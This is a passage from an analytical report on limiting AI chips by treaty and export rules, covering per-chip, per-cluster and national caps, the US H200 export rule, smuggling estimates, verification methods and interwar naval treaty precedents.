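CSIS says the aim was to keep the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule defined as training runs of 10^26 FLOP. The allocation alone would not have ensured this, because a country that put all 49,901 H100s into one cluster could have reached 10^26 FLOP in about 59 days at 40% utilisation. The rule would have worked only if each country spread its chips over many users, which is likely in an ordinary market but much less likely if a government wants a national model.

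CSIS also argues that the allocation would become stricter over time, because fewer of Nvidia's newer chips fit into it. It would hold 49,901 H100s, but only about 22,000 B200s or 13,200 GB300s. Having fewer chips is not in itself a loss, since the permitted TPP stays the same. The buyer does lose something with the GB300, because its TPP reflects its speed on 4-bit numbers. Based on the B300's specifications, 13,200 GB300s do about 60% as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100s and have 63% of their memory bandwidth. H200s have the same TPP as H100s and more memory bandwidth, so an allocation of H200s would read memory 2.3 times as fast as one of GB300s. Under a TPP limit, the older chip was therefore the better purchase for a country that mainly wanted to serve users.

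The strongest objections were political. CSIS expected the countries in the middle group to resent their permanent second-tier status and to build systems outside American control, perhaps with Chinese open models. It singled out Malaysia, where data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 MW in 2023 to about 3.5 GW by 2027. This prediction was never tested, because in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the government announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*). It formally repealed the rule in November 2026.

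The Commerce Department considered another quantity rule in early 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, the draft offered quick approval for up to 1,000 GB300s and required direct negotiations between governments once one organisation had 200,000 in a single country. Using CSIS's conversion, 200,000 GB300s have about 15 times the TPP of a Diffusion Rule allocation. The draft based its thresholds on the size of a buyer's project and did not cap a country's total. The department withdrew it within weeks.

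### The H200 rule

In January 2026 the United States combined a limit on each chip with a limit on quantity for exports to China. The rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security moved licence applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,824 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The B30A has a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s, but its TPP of about 30,000 is too high. The exporter must also have a US laboratory test each shipment and report the chip's link speed, memory capacity and peak power, though the rule doesn't limit these three.

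The quantity limit applies to each chip model separately. The total TPP of a model's exports to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total TPP of the units that American customers have bought for use in the United States since the model's launch. China's allowance for a model therefore grows only while Americans keep buying it. The limit also blocks a repeat of the H20, because a chip that Nvidia sold only in China would have an allowance of zero.

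CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, estimates the size of the allowance in three steps:

1. Nvidia had sold about two million H200s by the end of 2025, and AMD had sold enough of its comparable MI325X to equal another 97,000.
2. About 85% of these went to American users, or roughly 1.8 million H200-equivalents.
3. Half of that is about 890,000.

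The 85% figure is the weakest step in the calculation because CNAS inferred it from the American share of all AI computing power outside China in early 2025, not from sales of these two chips. The number of H200s is also an estimate. CNAS expects the allowance to grow little, because American buyers have moved on to newer chips. But if officials also approved H100s and every other chip eligible under the rule, China could import about 2.3 million H200-equivalents.

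The 850,000 H200s in this estimate have about 13.5 billion TPP, 17 times what the Diffusion Rule offered India. The 50% limit doesn't cap China's total, because it leaves out chips that Chinese factories make, which CNAS put at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s for 2026, and chips that Chinese companies already own or rent abroad. CNAS also points out that the administration can change the threshold or approve exports above it at any time.

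#### What has been shipped

American officials approved almost the whole estimated allowance within months. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department licensed 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese customers from December 2025 through May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked for. The figures come from a House of Representatives committee, and Reuters could not establish how many of the chips reached China.

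The number of H200s reaching China is probably much smaller than the limits allow. In May, ten Chinese companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia had delivered none. The buyers had reportedly pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which wants its technology companies to buy Chinese chips (Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, 2026, citing Reuters).

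Sales did begin later. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the H100 and H200 generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026, then said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), again citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The revenue is hard to reconcile with the stockpile, because $2.4 billion would pay for only 160,000 chips even at $15,000 each, which is less than IFP's estimate for the much weaker H20.

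So far, China's import policy has limited its purchases more than the American quota has. The quota will matter if Beijing loosens that policy, since the approvals already exist and the US licensing policy was still in place in November 2026.

### Capping production

A treaty could limit how many AI chips factories make, whereas an export quota limits what one country sells to another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) lists production caps, export controls and licensing as regulatory tools for a global "pause button" on AI. A production cap would restrict the supply of chips to the clusters that the draft treaty regulates.

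A country's stock changes each year according to

next year's stock = this year's stock + chips made at home + imports − exports − retired chips.

If a country receives the same number of chips each year, its stock settles at that number multiplied by the years a chip lasts. For example, if chips last five years, a country allowed to hold 10,000 of chip A could receive 2,000 a year. Officials could enforce this yearly limit at a few factories, without tracing every chip to its final buyer.

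The stock of computing power would grow quickly if production continued at today's rate, and would shrink only slowly if production fell. With sales of computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, everything sold to date equals only about 1.1 years (1 ÷ ln 2.5) of sales at the current pace. A treaty that froze production at today's level would therefore let the world's stock double in about 13 months and nearly quadruple in three years, compared with a 16-fold increase over three years if sales kept growing at the same rate. If production stopped altogether, the existing chips would keep running until they wore out.

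A production cap would have to use a unit such as TPP, since manufacturers could otherwise put more computing power into each permitted chip. The cap would limit only the world's total, so a treaty would need another rule to divide the output between countries. The Diffusion Rule showed how hard this is, since equal shares ignore population and shares based on current holdings preserve the American lead. The cap would also have to cover Chinese factories, because a limit at TSMC alone would not stop China's own production from growing.

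### Whose chips count

Suppose country X's companies own 6,000 of chip A at home and 2,000 abroad, and rent another 4,000 from a cloud company in another country. A foreign company also owns 3,000 chips in X and uses them for customers elsewhere. Whether X complies with a limit of 20 EFLOP/s depends on which of these chips the treaty counts.

| What counts towards X's total | Chips | Speed | Within the limit? |
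|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on X's soil | 9,000 | 18 EFLOP/s | Yes |
| Chips X's companies own | 8,000 | 16 EFLOP/s | Yes |
| Chips X's companies use | 12,000 | 24 EFLOP/s | No |
| All of these | 15,000 | 30 EFLOP/s | No |

If two countries use different rules, some chips count twice and others not at all. For example, if X counts the chips its companies own and the foreign company's home country counts the chips within its borders, the 3,000 foreign-owned chips appear in neither total.

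A count by territory would miss much of the computing power that Chinese companies use, because it is in data centres abroad. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a guest on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, said that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. Early in 2025 CSIS expected ByteDance to lease 628 MW of capacity in Malaysia by 2027, enough to run almost 360,000 H100s if 40% of the power goes to the processors. A count by territory would assign those chips to Malaysia.

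Some arrangements involve several countries. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides Chinese customers with computing power from chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and US officials suspect it of diverting chips to China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Depending on the rule, its chips in Malaysia could count toward Singapore's, Malaysia's or China's total.

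#### How US rules assign chips

US export law has moved from counting chips by territory towards counting them by use. Since November 2023 an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company receives them in a third country. The Commerce Department restated this rule in May 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026).

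The department had earlier advised that the export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. The remote-access rule of November 2026 departs from this advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the department has the authority to issue the rule, since the department had supported a bill that would grant this power and Congress has not passed the bill.

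The department now uses two tests. The first treats chips as going to a Chinese company if that company rents more than half of a data centre's computing power. According to Holland & Knight, the department says this has always been the law. The second test is the threshold of 12 million TPP.

A majority test alone leaves a gap. If a data centre with 100,000 H100s rents 49% of its capacity to one Chinese company, the test counts none of the chips as Chinese, although that company uses 49,000 of them. The 12 million threshold covers this case by a wide margin. Before the rule came out, Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

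If chips are counted by use, a country's total can change without any chips moving. According to the National Law Review, chips already installed abroad can come under the November rule if the operator starts renting them to a Chinese company. The rule exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or posts for users, as long as the exporter reports it. A similar exemption in a treaty would let a country hold large numbers of uncounted chips and switch them to training later.

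Counting chips by ownership depends on honest company records. CNAS says Huawei probably used another company, Sophgo, as a front to get nearly three million chips from TSMC.

Counting the chips on each country's territory is probably the best starting point for a treaty. Each chip is in exactly one country, so the national totals add up to the world total, and inspectors know where to look. But this works only if all the countries with large data centres join. Otherwise a country at its limit can pay for chips in a non-member state and use them remotely.

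### What a country can still do under a total

A limit on a country's total doesn't prevent it from concentrating its chips. If China imported all 850,000 H200s in CNAS's main estimate and connected them in one cluster, it could complete a training run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in about 86 days at 40% utilisation. That is roughly the size the growth trend implies for the largest runs of late 2026. The chips would draw about 600 MW and a whole site perhaps 1.5 GW, so the cluster would take time to build and be hard to hide. CNAS also judges that the allowance would be enough to train models that match or exceed the best American ones of January 2026.

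The limit of 20 EFLOP/s applies to the chips' peak performance, so a country can also train faster by using its chips more fully. Raising utilisation from 40% to 60% cuts the 10^26 FLOP run from 145 days to 96 without any new chips. A government could reassign chips to training from companies that use them to serve customers. A limit on the total computation of a training run would address this, but a limit on total hardware doesn't.

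Newer chips will improve on any quantity the treaty leaves unlimited. The example limits arithmetic, memory capacity and power, but not memory bandwidth. If a manufacturer doubled chip A's memory bandwidth and changed nothing else, the country could replace all 10,000 chips and read a model's weights twice as fast without changing its totals. A treaty body would have to revise the list of limited quantities as chip designs change, and members with the newest factories would have a reason to resist those revisions.

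Better software has a larger effect. At the threefold yearly gain cited in the draft treaty, 20 EFLOP/s could do after three years what 540 EFLOP/s would do today. Lowering the total to offset this gain would be harder than lowering the threshold at which a cluster needs monitoring, because countries would have to scrap or hand over chips they had already bought.

A fixed limit that binds only the weaker country can widen the gap between it and the stronger one. CNAS calculates that the American lead over China will grow if American computing power keeps growing about threefold a year while exports to China stay fixed. A treaty with equal totals would restrain the stronger country more, and each side would presumably insist on the kind of limit that favours it.

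### Why links have no national total

A country's total link speed is a poor measure of what its chips can do together. For example, a country could have 10,000 H100s in 1,250 unconnected servers. Each chip has 900 GB/s of NVLink inside its server, so the total is 9 PB/s, but no training run can use more than eight chips.

Connecting the servers with an ordinary data-centre network gives each chip another 100 GB/s, counting both directions. This raises the sum by 11%, to 10 PB/s, and lets all 10,000 chips work on one model. A limit of 10 PB/s would permit the servers with or without the network, while a limit of 9 PB/s would ban the network but let a country use the same allowance for more unconnected servers.

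Engineers measure a network by its bisection bandwidth instead. They divide the chips into two halves where the connection is weakest and add up only the links that cross the divide. The result is zero for the unconnected servers, and 5,000 × 50 GB/s, or 250 TB/s in each direction, for a network on which every chip can use its full connection. But bisection bandwidth describes a single network. Two clusters in different cities with 250 TB/s each do not give a country 500 TB/s, because hardly any data can pass between them.

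The January rule reflects this to some extent. It defines interconnect bandwidth for a single chip, as the sum of all its inputs and outputs except links to other chips in the same package, and does not total it across a shipment as it does TPP. A treaty's limits on links would have to apply to each chip or each cluster, even if all its other limits applied to the country.

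## How well can each kind of limit be verified?

Inspectors can check a limit on each chip by measuring the chip's specifications in a laboratory. For a limit on each cluster, they also need to find the clusters, including any that the owners did not declare. For a national limit, they need to count every AI chip in the country, which depends as much on sales records as on site visits.

### Testing a chip

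The January 2026 rule that opened H200 exports to case-by-case licensing requires an independent laboratory to test the chip before a shipment leaves the United States. The laboratory must confirm that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity are no higher than the exporter stated. The exporter must also declare peak power, but the rule does not list it among the figures the laboratory must confirm.

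The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company based in China or another arms-embargoed country may control it, and the laboratory may earn nothing from the export except its fee. The exporter sends the laboratory's certificate to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which can revoke a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason.

The laboratory may test a sample that it chooses from each batch. If a fraction f of the chips in a batch exceed the limit, the probability that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them is

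1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 5% of a batch exceed the limit, a sample of 59 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% do, the laboratory needs 299 chips for the same chance. The rule sets no sample size, but even 299 is small compared with shipments of thousands. Testing one chip may often be enough, because a factory makes every unit of a model to the same design.

The rule's definitions also make it hard to leave a fast memory connection out of the count. Memory bandwidth includes every connection between the processor and its memory chips, whether the memory is HBM or the cheaper type in gaming graphics cards. The only exception is a connection that already counts towards link speed.

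A test measures a chip's performance on the day of the test, but software can change how some chips perform after they are sold. Intel already sells processors with features it can switch on later through a product called Intel On Demand, which Ansari mentions as a precedent for licensing AI chips. A laboratory would therefore have to establish whether a low test result comes from the silicon or from a software setting.

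The choice of unit can cause a larger error than the measurement itself. Two honest laboratories testing the same B300 could report figures that differ by two-thirds if one used 8-bit speed and the other used TPP.

A treaty would need the same tests for Huawei's chips. A foreign laboratory could run them without visiting the factory if it could obtain a few chips. Chip limits are therefore the easiest to check, although the tests don't show how many chips exist or where they are.

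### Finding clusters

At a declared site, inspectors can count the chips and look at the cables between them. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, governments could start doing this immediately, using security cameras to check that declared chips stay in the building. Ansari cites a review by Barnett and colleagues that found no technical obstacle to regular inspections of data centres. The main constraint is labour, and an inspector sees the site only during the visit.

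Inspectors could check a limit on links in a similar way, if operators divided their chips into fixed sets with little traffic between them. According to *Mechanisms to Verify*, this would probably need physical access and minor changes to existing technology, but no access to the operator's code.

Undeclared sites are much harder to verify. The main public evidence on finding them comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

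Four sites are very little evidence. A classifier that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The 10 MW figure also rests on this one study, and *How to Catch a GPU* notes that it shows what is possible at that size without setting a lower limit. Intelligence agencies may do better with unpublished methods. The survey doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which would determine how many ordinary buildings inspectors had to visit for each data centre they found.

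AI facilities should become easier to detect at around 10 MW, because cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW AI facility fits into about 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have cooling towers, so a row of towers beside one stands out in a satellite image. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller buildings.

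| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Data centres at least this large worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The first and last counts are Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimates, which probably leave out many company-owned and Chinese data centres. The middle row is only a range between the other two. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they also photograph only the outside of the building and need permission to fly over it.

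#### Why electricity records help little at small sites

Electricity use seems to be only a partial cross-check, because AI chips aren't the only source of steady demand. They run day and night, while most commercial buildings use less power after hours, so a utility would notice a steady 10 MW load. But smelters, chip factories and paper mills have steady loads too, as do cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of these mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

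A 100 kW AI cluster is hard to pick out by its electricity use, because supermarkets, cold stores and telephone exchanges also run around the clock. The United States has millions of mid-size commercial electricity customers, so a test that wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of them would produce thousands of false leads.

Training a sizeable model doesn't necessarily take much power. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW. He also found no published study that measures how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training. Classifiers that also use network traffic and chip activity have identified training with 95% accuracy, but only with cooperative cloud providers, and nobody has systematically tested them against operators who try to evade them.

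Electricity records can still be useful alongside satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary from above may have an unusual electricity bill. A foreign government would need the utility's help to see the bill, though.

#### What this means for cluster thresholds

A cluster at Executive Order 14110's threshold would draw roughly 100 MW, ten times the size at which the classifier worked. A cluster at the remote-access rule's threshold would be more than ten times too small for the classifier. One at the draft treaty's threshold would be about 600 times too small, since it would have only two servers, which draw about 20 kW.

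These comparisons assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Concealment makes them considerably more uncertain, and *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Whistleblower programmes and interviews, which *Mechanisms to Verify* expects to be effective, could partly make up for this. They too work less well for small sites, which need fewer employees and suppliers than large ones.

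### Counting a country's chips

Epoch AI publishes estimates of how many of the world's AI chips each owner has. According to its *Methodology*, it uses manufacturers' revenue, prices and public statements to estimate how many chips they sold, then divides those chips among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and spending figures.

*How to Catch a GPU* used an edition of Epoch AI's estimates that put the total at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to specific companies. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres located only about three million, or 15% of the total.

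How complete the count is therefore depends on how a treaty assigns chips to countries. If it assigns them by the owner's country, an inspector could start with 78% of the world's stock. If it assigns them by location, the public starting point is 15%, although many owners could presumably say where their chips are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't cover location, and it counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so it doesn't show which country's companies use them.

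When a company publishes figures, the error in estimating its computing power is small. CoreWeave, a US company that rents out AI chips, has disclosed its chip count for certain years and its power capacity for every quarter of 2025. From this, Epoch AI estimates that it was running 781,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000, or about ±3%. Two checks support the estimate. Using the computing power per megawatt at another large data centre gives 734,000, 6% lower. The estimated fleet should also have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

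Other parts of the count are much less certain.

| Source of error | H100-equivalents | Share of 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold but not yet running | about 4 million | 20% |
| Owners outside China not traced individually | 3.36 million | 17% |
| One mistake in the data, since corrected | about 1 million | 5% |
| Chips smuggled to China | 0.29 to 1.6 million | 1 to 8% |

The first row comes from an Epoch AI estimate that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use. Inspectors who visited every data centre would therefore find about a fifth fewer chips than the sales records list, even if everyone had obeyed the rules. A treaty would have to define when a chip starts to count towards a limit. Sales records also don't record when an owner scraps a chip.

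The mistake in the third row arose because the "Other" category included some of Oracle's chips twice until April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. A treaty body with access to company books would avoid many such errors, but it would work with the same kind of data.

#### What the untraced share means for a cap

The untraced chips are a larger problem for some countries than for others. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that researchers could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. According to Epoch AI, the five largest American cloud and internet companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. Their total would rise by only 7% if all the missing million belonged to them, while China's total of 1.12 million would almost double if the chips were Chinese-owned.

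A million H100-equivalents in one cluster, running at 40% utilisation, could match the computing power used in the largest training runs expected in late 2026 in about 73 days. A large group of hidden chips is unlikely to be in one place, but a 5% error in accounting for the world's chips would still leave room for a frontier training run.

#### Smuggling and China's own production

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It approached the question from two sides:

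- For chips leaving legitimate channels, it added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000.
- For chips on sale inside China, it multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then allowed for chips that bypass these sellers. This gave a median of 700,000.

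Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumed 10 to 80%. At 80%, the 300,000 allegedly smuggled chips would imply a true total of 375,000, and at 10%, three million, before adjusting for false allegations.

Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. CNAS (2025) found press reports that together pointed to tens or hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips in 2024. Epoch AI based its estimate of the resale market partly on CNAS's model, and the analyst Aqib Zakaria started from CNAS's 2024 figure and reached a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

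Trade statistics offer a different kind of check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In the largest US criminal case, servers worth $2.5 billion contained an estimated 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Servers without AI chips and ordinary differences in record-keeping could explain some of the gap.

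Epoch AI's world total already includes smuggled chips as sales to someone, so counting them as China's only moves them out of the "other" category. Adding them to the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China through legal purchases and domestic production gives the following range.

| Estimate of smuggling | Smuggled chips | China's total |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 1.4 million |
| Median | 660,000 | 1.8 million |
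| High | 1.6 million | 2.7 million |

Suppose a treaty had capped China at two million H100-equivalents in 2025. The median estimate of China's holdings would have been 11% below the cap, and the high estimate 36% above it. If the treaty body accused China only when even the low estimate exceeded the cap, China could have held well over three million before being accused.

China's own production adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate of the Nvidia computing power that China bought legally is 400,000 H100-equivalents, so most of the 1.12 million is presumably Huawei chips and other Chinese hardware. Outsiders have to estimate production from factory capacity and memory supplies. For 2026, IFP's projection implies about 208,000 H200-equivalents and CNAS's figure is 390,000, but IFP's covers only chips with Chinese-made HBM. The difference is about a tenth of China's median total,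 so smuggling is the larger uncertainty for now, though that would change if Chinese production grew quickly.

### Tracking chips from the factory

Recording each chip when a factory makes it is the alternative to estimating the stock afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify* favours recording chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make AI chips and because a developer might train one model across many small sites.

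*How to Catch a GPU* describes a system that follows every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. Sales outside the system would normally be illegal, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop production. TSMC makes most of the advanced processor dies and dominates the packaging that joins them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the HBM, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Ansari notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips with features below 14 nanometres.

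Inspectors would get the best count of chips after packaging. Estimating output from the number of silicon wafers is unreliable because the share of usable chips varies. IFP cited a range of 60 to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the same number of wafers could produce up to a third more chips at the top of that range than at the bottom. Inspectors could also use memory deliveries as a second count. Each B300 contains eight stacks of HBM, so eight million stacks delivered for B300s would be enough for at most a million chips.

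Inspectors would need access to China's chip factories, because Taiwanese and South Korean records would not include the processors and memory that China makes for itself. These factories are central to China's effort to become self-sufficient. *How to Catch a GPU* describes building a secret factory for frontier AI chips as infeasible at present, so the problem is getting access to known factories, not finding secret ones.

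#### The chips that already exist

Factory tracking does not cover chips sold before it begins. How long those chips matter depends on how quickly new production adds to the total. After three years, they would make up about 6% of all chips if production kept growing at its current pace, but 27% if the treaty froze production at today's rate. These figures ignore retired chips. A treaty that limits production more strictly therefore depends for longer on an accurate first declaration of existing chips.

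A registry would give each chip an identity and record who owns it from manufacture to destruction. Ansari judges this feasible in the near term, though he notes that one proposed method, which identifies chips by tiny physical differences, needs more research. Inspectors can check the chips that owners declare against the registry.

Comparing a company's chip imports with an inventory of its sites can reveal missing chips, as it did for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's inventory of the company's sites found only about 86,000. The comparison doesn't show where the other 50,000 or so are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

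#### Checking where a chip is

Chips could also report their own location. In a design by Brass and Aarne, trusted servers around the world send a chip a coded question and time its answer. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond and the signal has to go there and back, so a chip that answers within a millisecond can be at most 150 km away. In practice the signal is slower than light and the chip takes time to reply, so the true distance is shorter.

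Ansari reports that a few dozen such servers would be enough and the system would cost under $1 million over several years. The H100 already has a secure processing area that could run the software. But the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and *Mechanisms to Verify* warns that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Ansari therefore considers the software version feasible soon but says a tamper-resistant version still needs research.

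This method works better for a national total than for a cluster limit. It can show that a chip is in eastern China rather than Texas, but not whether two chips 20 km apart belong to the same network. Even for national totals, it would be less reliable near borders, such as the one between Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor. A coarse location has a political advantage because it lets a government confirm that chips are in the country without revealing which buildings they are in.

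### What the researchers disagree about

Harack, Trager and colleagues are among the optimists. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they argue that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. They think rules on what data centres compute can't be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes requires special verification hardware in data centres and a jointly trusted facility that can check computations without exposing secrets. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can train across small data centres with hardly any loss, so verification has to cover small sites as well as large ones.

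*How to Catch a GPU* lists the checks in another such plan, which Baker and colleagues published in 2025. The plan has six layers of verification and includes on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, a registry of chip locations, production tracking, satellite images, intelligence sources and re-running some of the declared computations. It relies on many imperfect checks, each of which might catch what another misses.

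Ansari is more doubtful, finding that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of what a chip computed, are also the least mature. *Mechanisms to Verify* takes a middle position. It concludes that, with enough political will, verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, but that most of the approaches it reviews need years of research.

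Much of this disagreement concerns what known chips are doing. Harack and colleagues call determining this the central difficulty of verifying rules on AI development and deployment. A hardware limit avoids most of that difficulty, because an inspector who counts 10,000 chips doesn't need to know whether they are training a model or recommending videos. The mechanisms Ansari finds least mature therefore matter less for a hardware limit than for a limit on training runs.

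The more relevant disagreement is about whether inspectors know of all the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* treats monitoring declared sites and tracking new chips as manageable, and the search for hidden chips as the first part to fail when the threshold falls. Harack's and Baker's plans cannot solve this problem by monitoring declared sites better.

Rented computing power is the exception, because an inspector needs to know who is using the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies identify their customers. A national total that counted chips by the user's country would need customer records from every cloud company in the world. Ansari considers identity checks feasible in the near term for a single provider but notes that a customer can split its business among several.

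### Is a national total harder to verify than a cluster limit?

Whether a national total is harder to verify than a cluster limit depends on the cluster limit's threshold, because a national total covers all AI hardware while a cluster limit applies only above the threshold. If inspectors miss 100 sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each, the national count is 100,000 too low, but a cluster limit would apply to those sites only if its threshold were below 1,000.

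| Limit | What inspectors must know | Effect of missing the 100 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents per cluster | Where the very large sites are | None, unless the sites work together |
| 16 H100-equivalents per cluster | Where almost every chip is, and what it connects to | 100 undetected violations |
| 2 million H100-equivalents per country | How many chips the country has | The count is 5% too low |

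The high cluster limit is the easiest to check, because satellites can find 100 MW sites without anyone's cooperation and inspectors can ignore smaller ones. But training across several sites undermines this limit more than the others.

The low cluster limit is harder to check than the national total. To show that nobody has an undeclared cluster of 16 chips, inspectors must account for almost every chip, as they would for a total. They must also establish where in the country each chip is and which others it can communicate with, which a total doesn't require. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that if production tracking works, inspectors need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins. This applies to both limits and makes the first declaration the most important event in either system.

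Small errors also matter less under a limit on a country's total than under a cluster limit. The treaty body could set the national cap 5% lower to allow for the missing sites, but it has no similar way to compensate for unknown clusters. The missing sites would still matter. If training across all 100 wasted half of the arithmetic, they could together complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about two months at 40% utilisation.

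The advantage of limiting a country's total hardware depends on access to the records of manufacturers and cloud companies in every large member country. If a government refused access, other countries could still check a high cluster limit by satellite, but they would have to estimate the total. In the estimate for China, for example, the high figure is almost twice the low one.

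## What happened when earlier limits were set per unit or in total?

Governments have limited other equipment before, sometimes per unit, sometimes in total and sometimes both. The best-documented cases are warships between the world wars, American computer exports in the 1990s, and underground nuclear explosions.

### Warships

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), usually called the Washington treaty, to end a race to build battleships. The treaty measured ships by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. According to the blog Naval Gazing (2018), the five powers first had to agree on how to measure it. They settled on a "standard displacement" that leaves out the ship's fuel.

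| Type of ship | Limit on each ship | Limit on each navy's total |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | Yes (175,000 tons each for France and Italy) |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons, ten 8-inch guns | 135,000 tons each for the US and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, 60,000 each for France and Italy |
| Cruisers | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | None |

The battleship figures come from Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025), which also reports that the five navies had to scrap more than 1.6 million tons of old and new battleships.

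The treaty limited both the size of each carrier and each country's total carrier tonnage. The American total allowed five carriers of the largest normal size. Each country could also build up to two carriers of 33,000 tons from hulls that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States converted the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* in this way, and Japan the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. These larger ships counted towards the same total, so a navy could build bigger ships but not more tonnage overall. According to Naval Gazing, the limit on carriers' guns stopped anyone from building a battleship with a flight deck and calling it a carrier.

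#### The cruiser race

Cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships, had a limit on each ship but none on the total, so a navy could have as many 10,000-ton cruisers as it could pay for. The United States had wanted to extend its ten-to-six battleship ratio over Japan to other types of ship but failed to get agreement, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

Navies soon treated the 10,000-ton limit on cruisers as the standard size. GlobalSecurity's *Treaty Cruiser* describes it as both the upper and the lower bound of cruiser design, and says that a race to build "treaty cruisers" replaced the race in battleships. Pen & Sword's summary of *Warships After London*, a history of the period, says that France and Japan in particular used cruisers and submarines to make up for their inferiority in battleships.

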